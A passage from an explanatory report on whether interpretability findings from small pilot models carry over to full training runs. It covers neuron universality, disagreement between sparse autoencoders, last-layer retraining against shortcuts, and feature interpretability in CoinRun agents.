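The evidence for matching individual neurons is much weaker. Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT2-medium with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They recorded the activity of every neuron over 100 million tokens and found its most closely correlated neuron in each of the other copies. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons within each layer. For neuron $i$, the result is

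$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$ and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation after mixing. They called a neuron universal if this number was above 0.5. In one copy of GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified.

In GPT2-small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, a higher share than in the larger model tested, which could mean that universality falls as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open because they had no even larger models trained from several seeds. Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small, but only 1.26% of its neurons were universal, so something other than size must also matter.

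Networks could have the same features even if few of their neurons match, because each network could spread the same information across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. The neurons that did recur usually had clear meanings. Some responded to words that start with a particular letter, and others to medical text, plurals or negation. Negation is a shortcut to the answer "contradiction" in MNLI, but a model also needs to detect it to understand the sentence, so finding a negation neuron in a pilot would reveal little about whether the model had learned the shortcut.

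The general arrangement of neurons was more consistent across models. In GPT2-medium, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens become more common in the second half of the network, and neurons that lower such probabilities become common near the end. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether shared features matter more to a network than unshared ones. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), removing all the non-universal neurons, which were more than nine in ten of the total, hardly changed the models' predictions. Mahner and colleagues, by contrast, found that unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as shared ones. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models and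 found that the more widely shared concepts were also more important. But the training favoured concepts that helped to reconstruct all three models' activations, so it was less likely to find a concept that mattered to only one model.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree about one network

If a single neuron is the wrong unit, a sparse autoencoder might find better ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders that differ only in their random seed find the same units. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, so any difference had to come from the autoencoders.

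An algorithm paired the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has two lists of weights, one that determines when it activates and one that it adds back to the layer when it does. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner by both lists and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,000.

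Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder can miss features that a person would recognise. A developer who finds no watermark feature in a pilot model can't conclude from this that the model doesn't detect watermarks.

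Agreement between seeds was higher for smaller autoencoders, for those trained longer, and for an older type that penalizes activity instead of fixing the number of active features. Earlier studies, which used that older type with fewer features, had reported that autoencoders trained on GPT-2 from different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger language models, so the features of a full run may be harder to catalogue reliably than those of its pilot.

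These results don't refute universality, but they make it hard to test with sparse autoencoders. Suppose 35% of the features in a pilot's autoencoder matched features in the full run's. The networks might differ, or two autoencoders trained on a single network might agree about that much. To find out, a developer would need to train a second autoencoder on the pilot and measure how many features it shares with the first. If the networks have different widths, the autoencoders' weights can't be compared directly, so the developer would have to match features by the inputs that activate them.

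Published autoencoders can also make agreement look too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this is partly why another team found good matches between features in neighbouring layers.

### Containing a feature and relying on it

Even if a pilot and a full run contained the same features, they could rely on those features differently. For example, BERT and most of the RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues trained could detect grammatical features but still relied on surface cues.

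Last-layer retraining can test whether a network contains a feature separately from whether it uses that feature. A researcher trains a network on data with a shortcut, then retrains only the final layer on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. The final layer only weighs features that earlier layers compute, so if the network now correctly classifies examples where the shortcut suggests the wrong label, those layers must already have computed the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made a strong claim for this method in their title, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

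In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much of the damage this kind of change removes. They trained networks on "skewed" data, in which a shortcut is nearly always right, and on clean data, in which it carries no information. They also trained hybrids in which some layers learned from skewed data and the rest from clean data. Let $E(c, f)$ be the error on clean test images of a network with final layer $c$ and earlier layers $f$, with subscripts for skewed and clean training. The extra error from the skewed data is then

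$$E(c_s, f_s) - E(c_c, f_c) = [E(c_s, f_s) - E(c_c, f_s)] + [E(c_c, f_s) - E(c_c, f_c)].$$

The first bracket is the error that disappears when the final layer learns from clean data. (In the mixed case, $c_c$ is a final layer trained on clean data and adapted to the skewed layers below it.) The second bracket is the error that remains because the earlier layers have lost part of the core feature. The table gives the first bracket as a percentage of the extra error.

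| Architecture | Watermark (CIFAR-10) | Background (Waterbirds) | Gender (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 80.6 | 68.6 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 67.0 | 80.2 |
| VGG-11 | 75.7 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 80.7 | 79.8 | 87.9 |

On Waterbirds, the skewed data raised ResNet-18's error from 2.1% to 18.2%. Retraining only the final layer on clean data would reduce the error to about 7%. So the earlier layers still contained most of the features needed to recognise the birds, but the final layer relied too heavily on the background. These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, which is probably where they learned many of the bird features.

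In the reverse experiment, the earlier layers learned from clean data and only the final layer learned from skewed data. The watermark and background shortcuts then caused almost no extra error, while the gender shortcut caused up to 17.5% extra error, depending on the architecture. A final layer therefore usually does little harm unless the earlier layers have made the shortcut easy to use.

A list of a pilot model's features would not show how much weight its final layer gives each one, so the developer would still have to measure how much the pilot model relies on each suspected shortcut.

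These results also suggest that a developer who discovers a shortcut only after the full run may be able to remove much of the damage by retraining the final layer, at a small fraction of the cost of a new run. But the developer has to know which shortcut to balance in the new data. And Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the final layer alongside the others, so retraining it afterwards might not work as well.

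Corrections aimed at other layers may not transfer from a pilot to a larger network. DeiT-Ti encoded the watermark mostly in the second and third of its six blocks of layers, and VGG-11 mostly in the fourth. All four networks encoded gender mostly in the fifth. The dataset and the architecture together accounted for more than 80% of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't compare sizes of one architecture, so it is unknown whether a shortcut stays at the same relative depth as a network grows.

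### What a CoinRun agent's features depend on

How varied the training data is can affect what a researcher finds inside a pilot model. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents later ran past a moved coin. For each position in the game, they calculated how much different features raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and they found features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

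They then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers separately judged whether each agent's features responded consistently to the same objects and affected the estimate in a sensible way. The table averages over agents, and its last column also averages over both researchers.

| Training levels | Success on training levels, % | Success on new levels, % | Interpretable features, % |
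|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 |

The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and used irrelevant background objects to tell where it was. Suppose a developer plans a full run on 100,000 levels but trains a pilot agent on 300 to save effort. The pilot agent would do almost perfectly in training, and inspecting it would show that it relies heavily on background objects that the fully trained agent might ignore. The features that the fully trained agent will use might be missing from the pilot or too muddled to recognise.

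The trend is clearer than the individual scores, on which the two researchers could differ widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They suggest that interpretable features form when training is varied enough, but call this "highly unproven". Their criteria count a feature as less interpretable if it makes background objects matter, so the score partly measures the absence of shortcuts.

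Hilton and colleagues also tested whether an agent used the features they had named. When they edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they made the buzzsaws invisible, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Similarly, a developer who removed one grass feature from a pilot model could easily underestimate how much the model relies on grass.

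Measuring each feature's contribution on the training levels also cannot show how the agent will behave when features that always appear together are separated. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with the coin and the long wall that appear at the end of every training level. Suppose the agent's estimate of success should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The estimates on the training levels would be the same either way, so a developer needs levels where the coin and the wall are apart to tell which the network does.

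A smaller network can be easier to inspect. Hilton and colleagues used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the features for objects in one layer. But *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a similarly reduced network could learn the game Heist only with an unlimited supply of levels, while the original could learn it from a limited set. A developer who shrinks a pilot to make it easier to inspect may therefore have to give it more varied data than the full run will have, and the extra variety can change which features the pilot learns.
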